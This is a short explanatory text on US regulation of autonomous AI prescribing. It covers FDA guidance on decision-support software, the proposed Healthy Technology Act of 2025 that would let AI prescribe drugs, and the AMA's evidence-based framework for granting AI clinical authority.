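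The FDA's January 2026 guidance explains when decision-support software counts as a medical device. Under the relevant statute, software is exempt from regulation only if it meets several conditions. For instance, it can't analyse medical images, and a clinician must be able to review the basis for its recommendations without relying primarily on them. LaRocco and colleagues note that autonomous agents therefore fall under FDA regulation, since no clinician reviews their recommendations. Regulation doesn't always require a human to review each case. The FDA regulates the autonomous eye-screening devices, for example, but accepts their negative results without human review. When LaRocco and colleagues wrote, it had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

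H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. The bill requires authorisation by both the state and the FDA, although LaRocco and colleagues describe it as requiring one or the other. The state's authorisation would have to cover the drug being prescribed, so a state could take criticality into account by, for example, allowing allergy tablets and refusing blood thinners. The bill doesn't require states to do this, and it has no rule about confidence or escalation. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first.

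The central principle of the American Medical Association's framework for agentic AI is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, and the framework includes four questions to guide liability and licensure (Bruce, *AMA*, 2026). Unlike a confidence score, which applies to a single case, this evidence measures how often the AI is wrong over many cases. The principle fits a temporary requirement for human review better than a permanent one, since an AI that has to earn authority must also be able to gain it.
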